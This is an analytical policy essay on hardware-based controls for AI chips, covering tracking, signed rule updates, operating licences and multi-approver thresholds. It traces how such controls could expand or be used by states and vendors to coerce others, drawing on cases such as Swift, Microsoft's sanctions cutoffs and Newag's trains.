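Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud storage. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a list from child-safety organisations, and Apple staff would examine an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple promised to refuse such demands. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 an Apple executive gave much the same reason as the critics, that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

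Apple withdrew the system before any phone had used it, so the episode provides little evidence of whether such a promise would hold under pressure. It does suggest that opponents have the most influence before deployment, when *F* has not yet been spent.

Australia's contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, is a better test of a control already in use. In May 2020, less than three weeks after the launch, Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. The law overrode other laws that might have given the police access, and the government retired the app in 2022 without opening the data to them. But COVIDSafe found very few contacts whom human tracers had missed, so its data may have been worth little to the police.

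These cases help show which conditions made it easy for controls to expand. They cannot show how often controls expand, because people write about the ones that do.

### Nvidia's tracking software: from optional to required

No AI chip enforces a training limit, but the terms of one tool for monitoring chips have already changed. In December 2025, Nvidia described a new service, later called Fleet Intelligence, in the post *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. Customers who opted in would install a program on their servers that would send readings on each chip's use, settings and errors to a cloud service. Nvidia said the aims were to save power and detect overheating and failing parts. The software could read data but not change how a chip worked, and Nvidia said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

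Nvidia had taken the same position that August, after some American policymakers suggested kill switches for exported chips. It argued that the switches would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

In December 2025, TRT World reported, citing people familiar with the technology, that the optional software was also meant to help prevent smuggling by estimating a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The service became generally available in May 2026, and Nvidia said it included cryptographic checks on the integrity of each chip.

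On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The aim was to combat smuggling and diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the US Commerce Department will be able to use the results in its audits, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Congress was due to question Nvidia's chief executive that week about how the company's chips had reached China.

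TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet given a start date or explained how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reported that it also had not disclosed any penalties for providers that failed to comply.

In under a year, a maintenance tool that customers could decline became a compliance tool that some of them must use, and a government now uses the results too. The change was noticeable, since Nvidia announced it publicly and the press had reported the anti-smuggling purpose a year earlier, but the affected providers did not negotiate it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped it get approval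 for chips. He also complained that the latest export rules added a new layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

Aarne and Petrie say that verification-only designs would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power, because the user of a chip always knows what it is proving and can refuse an improper demand. The hardware does allow this, but a provider that must agree to prove its chips' location in order to buy them has little freedom to refuse. The supplier can also add to the list of required proofs later.

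As Nvidia describes it, Fleet Intelligence still cannot stop a chip. Nvidia would have to change the software or the chip's firmware to add that ability. Changing which customers must install the software would not be enough.

### The Chip Security Act and Foster's plan

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Bill Foster of Illinois introduced a matching bill in the House.

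*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic inspections at the buyer's site count, as does checking location by timing a chip's replies. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. Within a year of enactment, it would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern".

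The definition alone would also fit a device that shut chips down, but the first requirement is limited to location and inventory because its purpose is to detect diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) also concluded that the bill did not require a kill switch.

On 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, said the text had changed little. Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

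Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he would introduce a bill directing regulators to require tracking of exported chips and to require technology that stopped a chip from starting up without a proper export licence. This start-up check amounts to an operating licence. The Chip Security Act included tracking but not the start-up check.

So far this has happened through lawmaking rather than mission creep. Congress published the bill, industry groups criticized it, and a committee changed it, for instance by extending the first deadline from 180 days to a year. The last stage was less open because negotiators settled the wording in private and members will vote on it as a small part of a very large package.

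The bill's controls could more easily expand beyond their original purpose after enactment. In the committee's version, the Commerce Department has to assess whether "enhanced" mechanisms would be appropriate, and may then require them on exported chips without another vote in Congress. The scope of that power depends on what the assessment covers. If that included Foster's start-up check, a law that Congress passed to find smuggled chips would become the basis for disabling them. The department could still consult the public and publish its reasons, as it must when it writes the bill's rule on reporting suspected diversion.

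The debate over chip tracking shows how an existing capability can encourage further use. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore using "new and existing" location features. Transformer cited estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Eastland noted that an industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia imposes a form of tracking on its own customers.

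The bill would let the Commerce Department keep records of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants those records to be compulsory, partly because they could later help verify an international treaty on AI. This openly proposes a second use for the records before the first has begun. The second use may well be a good idea, but the companies handing over the records would not have agreed to it.

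### Four small changes to the example rule

Someone could turn the limit of 10^26 operations into a control on content or customers through a series of amendments that each look modest.

| Change to the rule | New information the chips need | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A lower limit | None | Nobody |
| Only approved models may run | Which model each chip is running, and a current list of approvals | Developers and an approving body |
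| No model may produce certain outputs | The content of what users receive, and a test for forbidden content | The chip's own data stream and whoever writes the test |
| Certain customers may not use the chips | Who is behind each computation | Cloud companies, from identity checks |

Lowering the limit requires no new code or data, and its purpose may stay the same, since better training methods can make smaller runs dangerous. But the change can completely alter who is affected. At the rate assumed earlier for H100 chips in large runs, a limit of 10^23 operations would apply to a laboratory that used 100 chips for 29 days and paid about $140,000 to rent them. The approvers could reach that limit by halving the existing one ten times, with a plausible reason each time.

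A list of approved models blocks every model that isn't on it. It also extends the rule from training models to using them. The chip could identify a finished model by a fingerprint of its weights, but any customer who adapted the model would change the fingerprint and have to apply for approval again. Aarne and Petrie describe a scenario in which such a list might be justified. After a major AI incident, governments might ban all computations above a moderate size and then add exceptions for those known to be safe. The list would start as an emergency measure, and the approving body would have power over every new model until somebody ended the emergency.

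The chip would have to do far more to enforce a ban on outputs. A language model produces numbers that stand for fragments of words, and the numbering differs between models, so the guarantee processor would first have to turn the numbers back into text and then judge it. Apple's plan relied on a list of known images, but such a list would be of little use here because a model can produce something new each time. The chip would need a classifier that judged meaning, and classifiers make mistakes. If a service gave a billion answers a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one in 10,000, it would block 100,000 legitimate answers every day.

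This step also changes the purpose from preventing dangerous capabilities to controlling expression. Requiring unanimity among major states would block many such rules. For example, China's 2023 regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which the other states would be very unlikely to approve. They might approve a ban on copying protected works, however, because nearly every state has a copyright law. Requiring international consent therefore protects better against one government's censorship than against restrictions that governments share.

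Of these steps, a list of barred customers depends least on anything a chip can observe. The same chip may work for dozens of customers in a day, and its calculations don't show who they are. A cloud company would have to check each customer's identity and attach a signed statement to every job. There is already demand for such a list. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That rule applies to companies. Enforcing it through chips would stop a cloud company's honest mistake, but not a shell company with false papers, a method smugglers already use, according to Transformer. It would also attach every lawful customer's name to their work.

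An update that makes chips collect a new kind of information is a useful warning sign, because reviewers can detect it in the code. Approvers could require extra signatures for any such update, as they could for a new interpreter. This check would not catch an update that only lowers the limit on computing power, because that requires no new information. It also would not have caught the police use of TraceTogether data, which the app already collected.

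### How far the proposed restraints would hold

Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be abused in many ways, and they suggest several restraints. The simplest is for any agreement to state that it is exclusively about genuine threats to international security. States could also add protections to their national laws or constitutions.

Singapore and Australia suggest how to write such a limit. In Singapore a minister's promise did not prevail over general police powers, whereas in Australia a statute that named the forbidden uses and overrode other laws did. "Genuine threats to international security" is much vaguer than "contact tracing", so a government could argue that it covers false news during a crisis, or a company that trades with an enemy. A list of excluded purposes, such as copyright, political speech and debt collection, would leave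 less room for such arguments. But a legislature can repeal its statute, and chips would enforce a correctly signed rule even if it was unlawful.

Aarne and Petrie also want enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal communication devices. This would keep the rules off people's phones and probably off gaming computers, whose chips they think an agreement could exempt. But a person who asks a chatbot a question on a phone usually gets the answer from a data centre, so a ban on outputs there would still affect that person. The exemption for consumer chips would also be a policy choice, since it is technically possible to restrict them. Nvidia did so when it put its mining limiter on gaming cards.

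The baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would offer firmer protection. A chip would run anything if it could confirm that it was in a small enough cluster with limited outside connections, so nobody could censor small models everywhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the maximum cluster size at about what malicious users could obtain anyway.

If the baseline permitted clusters of 64 H100 chips, such a cluster could perform about 8 × 10^23 operations a year at the same assumed rate. It could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in about 140 days, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than 120 years. A university or newspaper with its own cluster could therefore escape a ban on outputs or a list of barred customers by letting its update expire. Customers of a large cloud company would not have this option, because the right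 to let an update expire would belong to the company as owner of the chips, and the company would lose most of its business if they fell back to the baseline.

A baseline that protects freedom can also protect dangerous uses. Aarne and Petrie warn that better algorithms could eventually make even computations below a fixed limit dangerous. If 64 chips could one day train a model that helped to make a weapon, the approvers would be unable to restrict that training on chips already sold. Knowing this in advance, they would probably make the baseline small. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that early versions of the technology could include a baseline. They expect major states to find a baseline alone unacceptable, because it would shut those states out of frontier research indefinitely.

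Rules about future rules would address function creep most directly, by making some updates invalid no matter how many approvers signed them. Petrie and colleagues thought such rules were probably infeasible in early versions, partly because it is hard to define what to forbid. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a principle that future rulesets must not favour or disadvantage particular states, which they see no technically precise way to express. A narrower prohibition, such as a ban on reading customers' identities, might be easier to write but might later block a rule that everyone wanted.

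A ratchet, which lets rules only loosen, avoids the problem of definition. Starting from a plain limit of 10^26, it would block all four changes in the table, and owners would not have to fear a later update that made their chips report to an authority. It would also prevent approvers from adding the start-up licences that Foster proposed. But it would rule out stricter limits too, and Aarne and Petrie point out that approvers could not force owners to install a repair if the first version failed to block everything it should. A ratchet would therefore suit a regime whose rules start very strict and are expected to loosen.

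## How states and vendors could use control of updates to coerce others

Approvers can gain power over chip owners without writing a new rule. If chips stop working without a fresh signature, approvers could threaten to withhold it to win concessions in a trade dispute or other matters unrelated to AI. No state has made this threat, because no AI chips in service are known to depend on such signatures. But states have used a payment network for similar leverage, sanctions have cut organisations off from their office software, and a train manufacturer allegedly disabled its customers' trains.

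### How hubs give states power

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can use economic links between countries to coerce others. Networks for payments or data tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines what the state gains as a bargaining advantage. A state can have this advantage without carrying out its threat.

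To watch others through a hub or cut them off from it, a state needs physical or legal control of the hub, as well as suitable laws and agencies at home. It must be able to compel companies to hand over data if it wants to watch others, and to order companies to exclude them if it wants to cut them off. The United States could get data from internet companies but was poorly equipped to make them exclude others, because it had committed to leaving online business largely free of government control. If hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. Neither method works well without a hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one state to control the whole market.

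### Iranian banks and Swift

Farrell and Newman's main example is Swift, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

Governments first wanted information from Swift. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to Swift's records, and Swift refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. Swift found the subpoena hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of the records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data to trace terrorist financing.

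In February 2012, a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on Swift if it kept serving Iranian banks. The EU prohibited the service in March, and Swift disconnected the banks on the 17th. Swift has always described itself as following the law. In *Iran sanctions agreement* (2015), it stated that only governments and legislators could decide to lift sanctions. According to Swift (2016), the EU lifted the ban in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran, after inspectors had verified that Iran had met its commitments.

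In 2018 the United States left that agreement and restored its sanctions, but this time the EU objected. According to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018), the US government warned Swift that it could face sanctions, while the EU tried to forbid it from complying. In November, Swift suspended some Iranian banks' access to its messaging system. It called the suspension regrettable and said it was acting for the stability of the financial system, according to Inquirer's *US sanctions* (2018).

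Iranian officials played down the damage. The head of the central bank said Iran had expected the sanctions and made plans with its trading partners, according to Armenpress' *Iranian cenbank considers alternatives for SWIFT* (2018). Al Bawaba's *Iran Disputes the Financial Ramifications of SWIFT on Currency* (2018) reports the bank's statement that Swift neither keeps accounts nor settles payments. That is accurate, but banks still need a way to send payment instructions. Farrell and Newman report that Iran's foreign minister had made ending the Swift ban a priority in the nuclear talks, which suggests the ban hurt, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the other sanctions on Iran.

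The two episodes suggest different answers to whether shared control can restrain a single state. In 2012, the United States and the European Union acted together, and Farrell and Newman thought the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition. In 2018, Swift gave in to American pressure despite a European law meant to protect it.

### Chip updates as a hub

Updatable chip rules would create a central point of control, because every chip would need signatures from the same approvers. The approvers could cut owners off by withholding signatures or operating licences, and could watch them through attestations and location checks. Swift, the interbank messaging network, became a similar hub because banks found it convenient, whereas designers would create this one on purpose. The legal conditions for using this control are partly in place already, since Nvidia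 is an American company and the US Commerce Department has broad powers over its exports.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls tracking combined with remote disablement "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". He compares it with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. Rumours that the jet has a hidden kill switch were false, but the jet depends on software updates, maintenance and intelligence that flow through the United States. An ally that lost access to these could lose much of the use of its jets.

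A lockdown could do more damage than exclusion from Swift, because a bank without Swift can fall back on slower ways of sending instructions, while a locked chip does no work. But Swift could exclude banks by name, whereas a basic flexHEG update works on any chip that receives the file, so approvers who simply stopped signing updates would lock their own chips too. The lockdown would also take effect slowly, because each chip runs until its current update expires.

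Many countries would be exposed even without chips of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. A customer in any other country depends on the cloud company and that company's government, as well as on whoever approves updates to the chips' rules.

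### What different signature thresholds allow

In the basic procedure, a new ruleset needs every approver's signature, but an extension of the current rules needs only some of them. Suppose it needs *e* signatures out of *n*. To block it, a group has to leave fewer than *e* approvers willing to sign, which takes

*n* − *e* + 1

members. Any *e* approvers can also sign an extension without telling the others and keep old rules alive on their own chips. The numbers needed for blocking and for a secret extension always add up to *n* + 1. Raising the threshold by one signature therefore makes secret extensions harder and blocking easier by the same amount. Only a larger group of approvers can make both harder.

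The formula shows how the two dangers described earlier arise with three approvers. If *e* = 1, approvers cannot threaten each other with lockdown, but any one of them can secretly extend an old limit. If *e* = 2, any two can threaten the third with lockdown. If *e* = 3, a secret extension needs all three approvers, but any one of them can stop all the chips.

The threat by two against one is serious because the two do not have to lock their own chips. They can sign an extension, install it in their own data centres and withhold the file from the third. In general, a group that wants to lock the others' chips while its own keep running must have enough signatures for an extension and leave the others with too few. If an extension needs signatures from *e* of *n* approvers, the group needs at least the larger of *e* and *n* − *e* + 1 members, which is always a majority. The table shows the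 results for five approvers.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can secretly keep old rules | Who can stop every chip, including their own | Who can lock the others and keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one | Only all five | Nobody |
| 2 of 5 | Any two | Any four | Any four |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two | Any four |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five | Any one | Nobody |

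In a system with five approvers, those who fear blackmail more than cheating should prefer requiring two signatures to requiring four. Either way, it takes four approvers to lock out the fifth. But if four signatures are required, any two approvers could shut down the whole system by refusing to sign, which they couldn't do if only two were required. The drawback of requiring only two is that any two approvers could cheat together.

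A public update log could remove the threat of selective lockdown. If chips accepted an extension only after the complete signed message appeared in the log, the target could copy the message and install it too. A log of fingerprints alone would not help, because the target would still lack the signatures. A complete log would not help either if extensions could name the devices they applied to.

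These counts assume that approvers decide independently. If three of the five are allies who follow one government, a threshold of three gives that government every power in the table. The same caution applies to weighted votes. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a rule that requires *k* of *n*, but it needs *n* − *k* + 1. For example, blocking a five-of-seven rule takes three votes.

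A threat to stop every chip is most believable from an approver with little to lose. On the figures above, the United States would lose about five times as much computing power as China in a worldwide lockdown, and an approver with hardly any chips would lose almost nothing directly. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this, because weaker approvers could use the threat to demand a fair share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. But those approvers could also use it to demand anything else.

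States outside the group of approvers would have no signature to withhold from an update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver, and that a few multinational companies might be important enough to negotiate a vote. A shared approver would protect a small state only when its partners took its side.

### The one-sided failure

In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state secretly frees its own chips from the rules, perhaps by finding a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware or stealing signing keys. It could then use its position as an approver to keep everyone else bound by the rules.

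Suppose approvers A, B and C have agreed on the limit of 10^26 operations, and A finds such a flaw. At the rate assumed earlier for H100 chips, A could use a million of them to complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days. If B and C discover the run, they will want to lift the limit on their own chips, but a new ruleset needs all three signatures and A can refuse to sign. A can also refuse to sign extensions. If an extension also needs all three signatures, B's and C's chips will lock as their updates expire, while A's keep running.

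If an extension needs only two signatures, B and C can keep their chips running without A, but the old limit still applies to them. A lower threshold for extensions therefore prevents the lockdown without removing A's original advantage.

The approvers could agree in advance that any two of them may lift the limit in an emergency, so that A could no longer keep B and C bound. But a chip cannot detect whether there is an emergency, so any two approvers could end the agreement whenever they liked. The enforced rules would give little more protection against sudden withdrawal than a verification-only agreement, which also depends on each side's fear of what the others would do.

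A's rivals may notice in time if its engineers have to open each enclosure by hand, but they probably won't if a firmware flaw lets A disable the rules on all its chips at once. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even the possibility of such a failure could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

### Microsoft, a prosecutor and an oil refiner

In 2025, two organisations reportedly lost access to office software after governments imposed sanctions. Both cases show how sanctions can take effect through a vendor, although neither involved a chip or a signed update.

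President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, the company stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected, to keep the court's services running. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reported Microsoft's claim that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. The court had not responded at that point.

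The two sides disagree about who disconnected Khan, but neither disputes that he lost the account after the sanctions. If the court disconnected him to protect everyone else's access, the sanctions worked without an order from Microsoft. Similarly, if approvers threatened to lock a cloud company's chips, the company might drop the customer they disliked before any chips were locked.

In the second case, EU sanctions reached an Indian company through an American supplier, even though India had not joined them. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner of which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. Days later, Nayara lost access to Microsoft services and its own data. It sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted without notice on its own reading of the EU sanctions, although neither American nor Indian law required it to. Microsoft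 restored the services within about a week and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running.

Nayara's quick recovery offers chip owners only limited reassurance. Microsoft could restore the accounts by itself, but if several governments caused a lockdown by refusing to sign, a court in the owner's country might have no authority over any of them.

### The alleged locks in Newag's trains

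A vendor can also have commercial reasons to coerce its customers. In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, serviced them. SPS hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who reported in December 2023 that they had found code in the trains' software that disabled a train if it spent at least ten days at the coordinates of certain rival workshops. Replacing parts triggered other versions of the code. The researchers also found undocumented ways to unlock the trains from the driver's cab.

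Newag denied putting such locks in its software. It suggested that someone else had tampered with the trains, described the accusations as a smear by a competitor, and sued SPS and the researchers. The researchers had found similar code in trains belonging to several operators, which makes tampering at a single workshop a less likely explanation but does not show who wrote the code or why.

A chip vendor with sole control of updates could use them to coerce customers, for example by slowing down chips connected to a rival's networking equipment. Requiring signatures from several approvers would stop the vendor from releasing such an update alone. But the approvers might still rely on the vendor's engineers to write the code, and they could mistake a condition about unfamiliar equipment for a safety check.

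Chip owners would also find it harder to investigate. SPS could give the researchers access to the trains' computers, but the secure enclosure is designed to keep people out of the guarantee processor, so owners would have to rely on published source code, reproducible builds and attestation.

Hardware makers could also build a means of coercion into the chips. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each of two rival blocs make the protective parts for the other's chips. They think this might work for the secure enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict its rival's chips.

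### What suspicion did to the H20

A vendor may lose customers even if it has no power to disable their chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government restricted it as well in April 2025, and in July Nvidia said it expected to resume sales. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown technology was ready.

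Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and in August it denied that they contained kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had nonetheless urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Its finance chief attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

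The accusation probably contributed to the poor sales, but China also wanted to support its own chip makers, and the regulator's concern may have been partly a pretext. Nvidia could at least deny that the mechanism existed, but a vendor of flexHEG chips with updatable rules would have to admit that the chips could lock, and then persuade customers that nobody would abuse this.

### Whether targets can escape by building alternatives

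Some people expect coercion to undermine itself because its targets will build or buy alternatives. Farrell and Newman partly agree, arguing that states stay in a network only while staying harms them less than leaving would. They give the example of China, which reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States cut off the Chinese company ZTE. They think the greatest danger to American power would come from allies, who control other important hubs or could build them.

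China's chip industry provides some evidence for this view. Reuters reported in 2026, citing the research firm IDC, that Chinese companies supplied about 41 per cent of the AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, compared with about 55 per cent for Nvidia. But these shares overstate China's progress, because most Chinese cards are slower. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire favours export controls, and his estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about Huawei's output, but Huawei would still trail Nvidia even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

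These figures also do not measure a response to chip rules. American export controls and China's own industrial policy had already been pushing Chinese customers towards domestic chips for years.

Khan could move to another email provider because suitable ones already existed. Other targets have found it harder to replace what they depended on. The EU committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it is on course for only 11.7 per cent. After the 2018 dispute over Swift, France, Germany and Britain created a separate channel for trade with Iran, called INSTEX. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

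A threat to withhold updates from AI chips would take effect much faster than the targeted state could replace the chips. An update might last 90 days, while a new chip industry takes many years to build, so the state could give in to several demands before it had an alternative. Repeated threats would still be unwise, because each one would strengthen the state's case for paying to build that industry.

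A state that switched to chips of its own design to escape coercion could also leave out the limit of 10^26 operations, which would undermine the original purpose of the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that restrictions on AI push users towards suppliers that nobody supervises. It mentions a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Ansari adds that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes hardware rules possible, may not last much longer than it takes to develop and deploy them. Coercion could make that concentration end sooner.

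### Whether proof without enforcement adds power

Another reply is to use verification-only chips, which nobody can threaten to lock. Aarne and Petrie argue that such chips would add little to governments' power, because owners know what they are proving and can refuse. They are right that these designs would leave governments and vendors no way to lock chips already sold. But the information owners provide could still help a government decide whom to punish by other means.

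A verification-only agreement relies on retaliation through other channels. Aarne and Petrie expect states to retaliate this way if another state fails to prove that it has followed the rules. That is a legitimate use of the proofs, but a government could also use the same information in an unrelated dispute. For example, it could find out which companies a rival depends on for computing power and then ban sales to those companies.

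Swift collected records to deliver payment instructions, and the US Treasury later used them to follow terrorists' money. Location data from chips could be reused in the same way. Kellerman notes that the American government could subpoena it from exporters even if nobody set up a central database. He also reports that a start-up had already estimated an H100's position to within 500 kilometres by timing its exchanges with Google data centres. The Commerce Department's plan, described earlier, to use results from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence in audits would be a more direct example of such reuse.

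The more a proof reveals, the more it helps a would-be coercer. A proof that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations reveals little about the owner, but a list of chips with their serial numbers and locations comes close to mapping a country's AI industry. Designers could limit proofs to a yes or no for each data centre and encrypt them so that only an agreed inspection body could read them. But someone has to count the chips to notice missing ones. Aarne and Petrie want registries of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres for this reason, and these registries would be valuable to anyone planning sanctions.

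Even well-informed sanctions would act more slowly than a lockdown. If a country replaces a quarter of its chips each year, a complete ban on new sales would shrink its fleet by about a quarter in the first year. Letting updates expire could stop the whole fleet within 90 days. Verification-only designs therefore considerably reduce the power to coerce, but a government that controls the supply of new chips keeps some of it, and the proofs may help it choose its targets.

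### How far anyone has designed multilateral approval

If some chips must enforce rules, the obvious safeguard against coercion is to require several states to consent to changes in those rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls for an institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Aarne and Petrie expect rule changes to need the consent of a range of states.

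They also propose a simple protection for operating licences. A chip would accept a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. With five such states, a government would have to persuade the other four before it could disable a rival's chips. The drawback is that any one of the five could keep a smuggler's or a dangerous laboratory's chips running. This is the same choice as requiring only one signature for extensions, but applied to individual devices. It makes sense if states fear unjust shutdowns more than they fear one another's carelessness.

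The technical part of multilateral approval is fairly advanced on paper. Petrie and Aarne have sketched a program that checks several signatures and worked out the main consequences of different voting rules. They also describe an international body that would set hardware standards, oversee production and keep the registries.

The political part is much less developed. Ansari reviews several international proposals, including a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with registries and offline licences, and finds that all are still concepts or in early negotiation. An agreement would have to settle which states hold keys, how to admit a new approver, and who signs for a country with two rival governments. It would also need a deadline for signing or refusing, since an approver could otherwise block an update by delaying, without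 having to defend a veto.

A signature requirement also cannot protect approvers from pressure outside the system. In 2018, European governments had legal authority over Swift and opposed cutting off the Iranian banks, but the threat of American sanctions mattered more to Swift than European law did. A powerful state could similarly pressure another approver into signing an update by threatening it with tariffs or its chip suppliers with sanctions, and the chips would accept the coerced signature as valid.

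## How a government could turn chip rules against rivals at home

Requiring several states to approve each rule protects those states from one another but does little to protect the people who live in them. Each state's signature comes from a domestic office, such as a ministry, regulator or security agency. The other approvers can see that the signature is valid, but not whether the office consulted parliament or just followed the president's order. Aarne and Petrie mention in a footnote that a state could split its votes among independent representatives, but they expect governments to make those representatives vote as a bloc.

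The other states may also have no say over individual chips. Aarne and Petrie describe devices that each need an operating licence from the government of the country where the owner uses them. They think such licences could help against smuggling and malicious use, but they warn that the government could abuse its power over individual users. No government appears to issue such licences yet. A dispute over what the American military buys provides the best recent evidence of how a government might behave.

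### How an operating licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how to build licensing into the AI chip itself. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit throughout the chip. Each would control a minor but essential function, such as routing data, and would perform it only while it had permission:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero operations, so the chip cannot work.
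2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends these numbers to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each number with its private key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

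Owners cannot reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number each time. To run a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Together, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

The authority can refuse a licence by doing nothing. Petrie leaves open who should decide, and mentions domestic regulators and states in an international agreement as options. One of his stated goals is to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work. But the countermeasures he lists deal with hidden backdoors, stolen or destroyed keys and broken communications, and none of them would restrain an authority that refused to sign.

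### Why licences make it easy to single out a target

An authority can't learn anything about a chip from a random number the chip produces, so it could in principle approve anonymous licence requests. But it could then no longer refuse smugglers, and refusing them is one of the main reasons for having licences. In practice, the authority would want to know who was asking, and could then refuse anyone it chose.

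Governments have good reasons to want the power to stop particular chips from working. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that reported some chips lost could prove it was refusing them licences, which would give other states less to fear. The same power would let the state stop a critic's chips from working.

A general rule is harder to aim at one company, because it might also affect the government's supporters. A regional lock, under which chips work only near an authorised server, can be aimed more narrowly. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever owns the servers can choose where chips work but cannot discriminate among devices. A critic who rents chips in a large data centre would therefore have some protection, because the government would have to disable everyone else's chips there too, but a company with its own data centre in a remote area would not.

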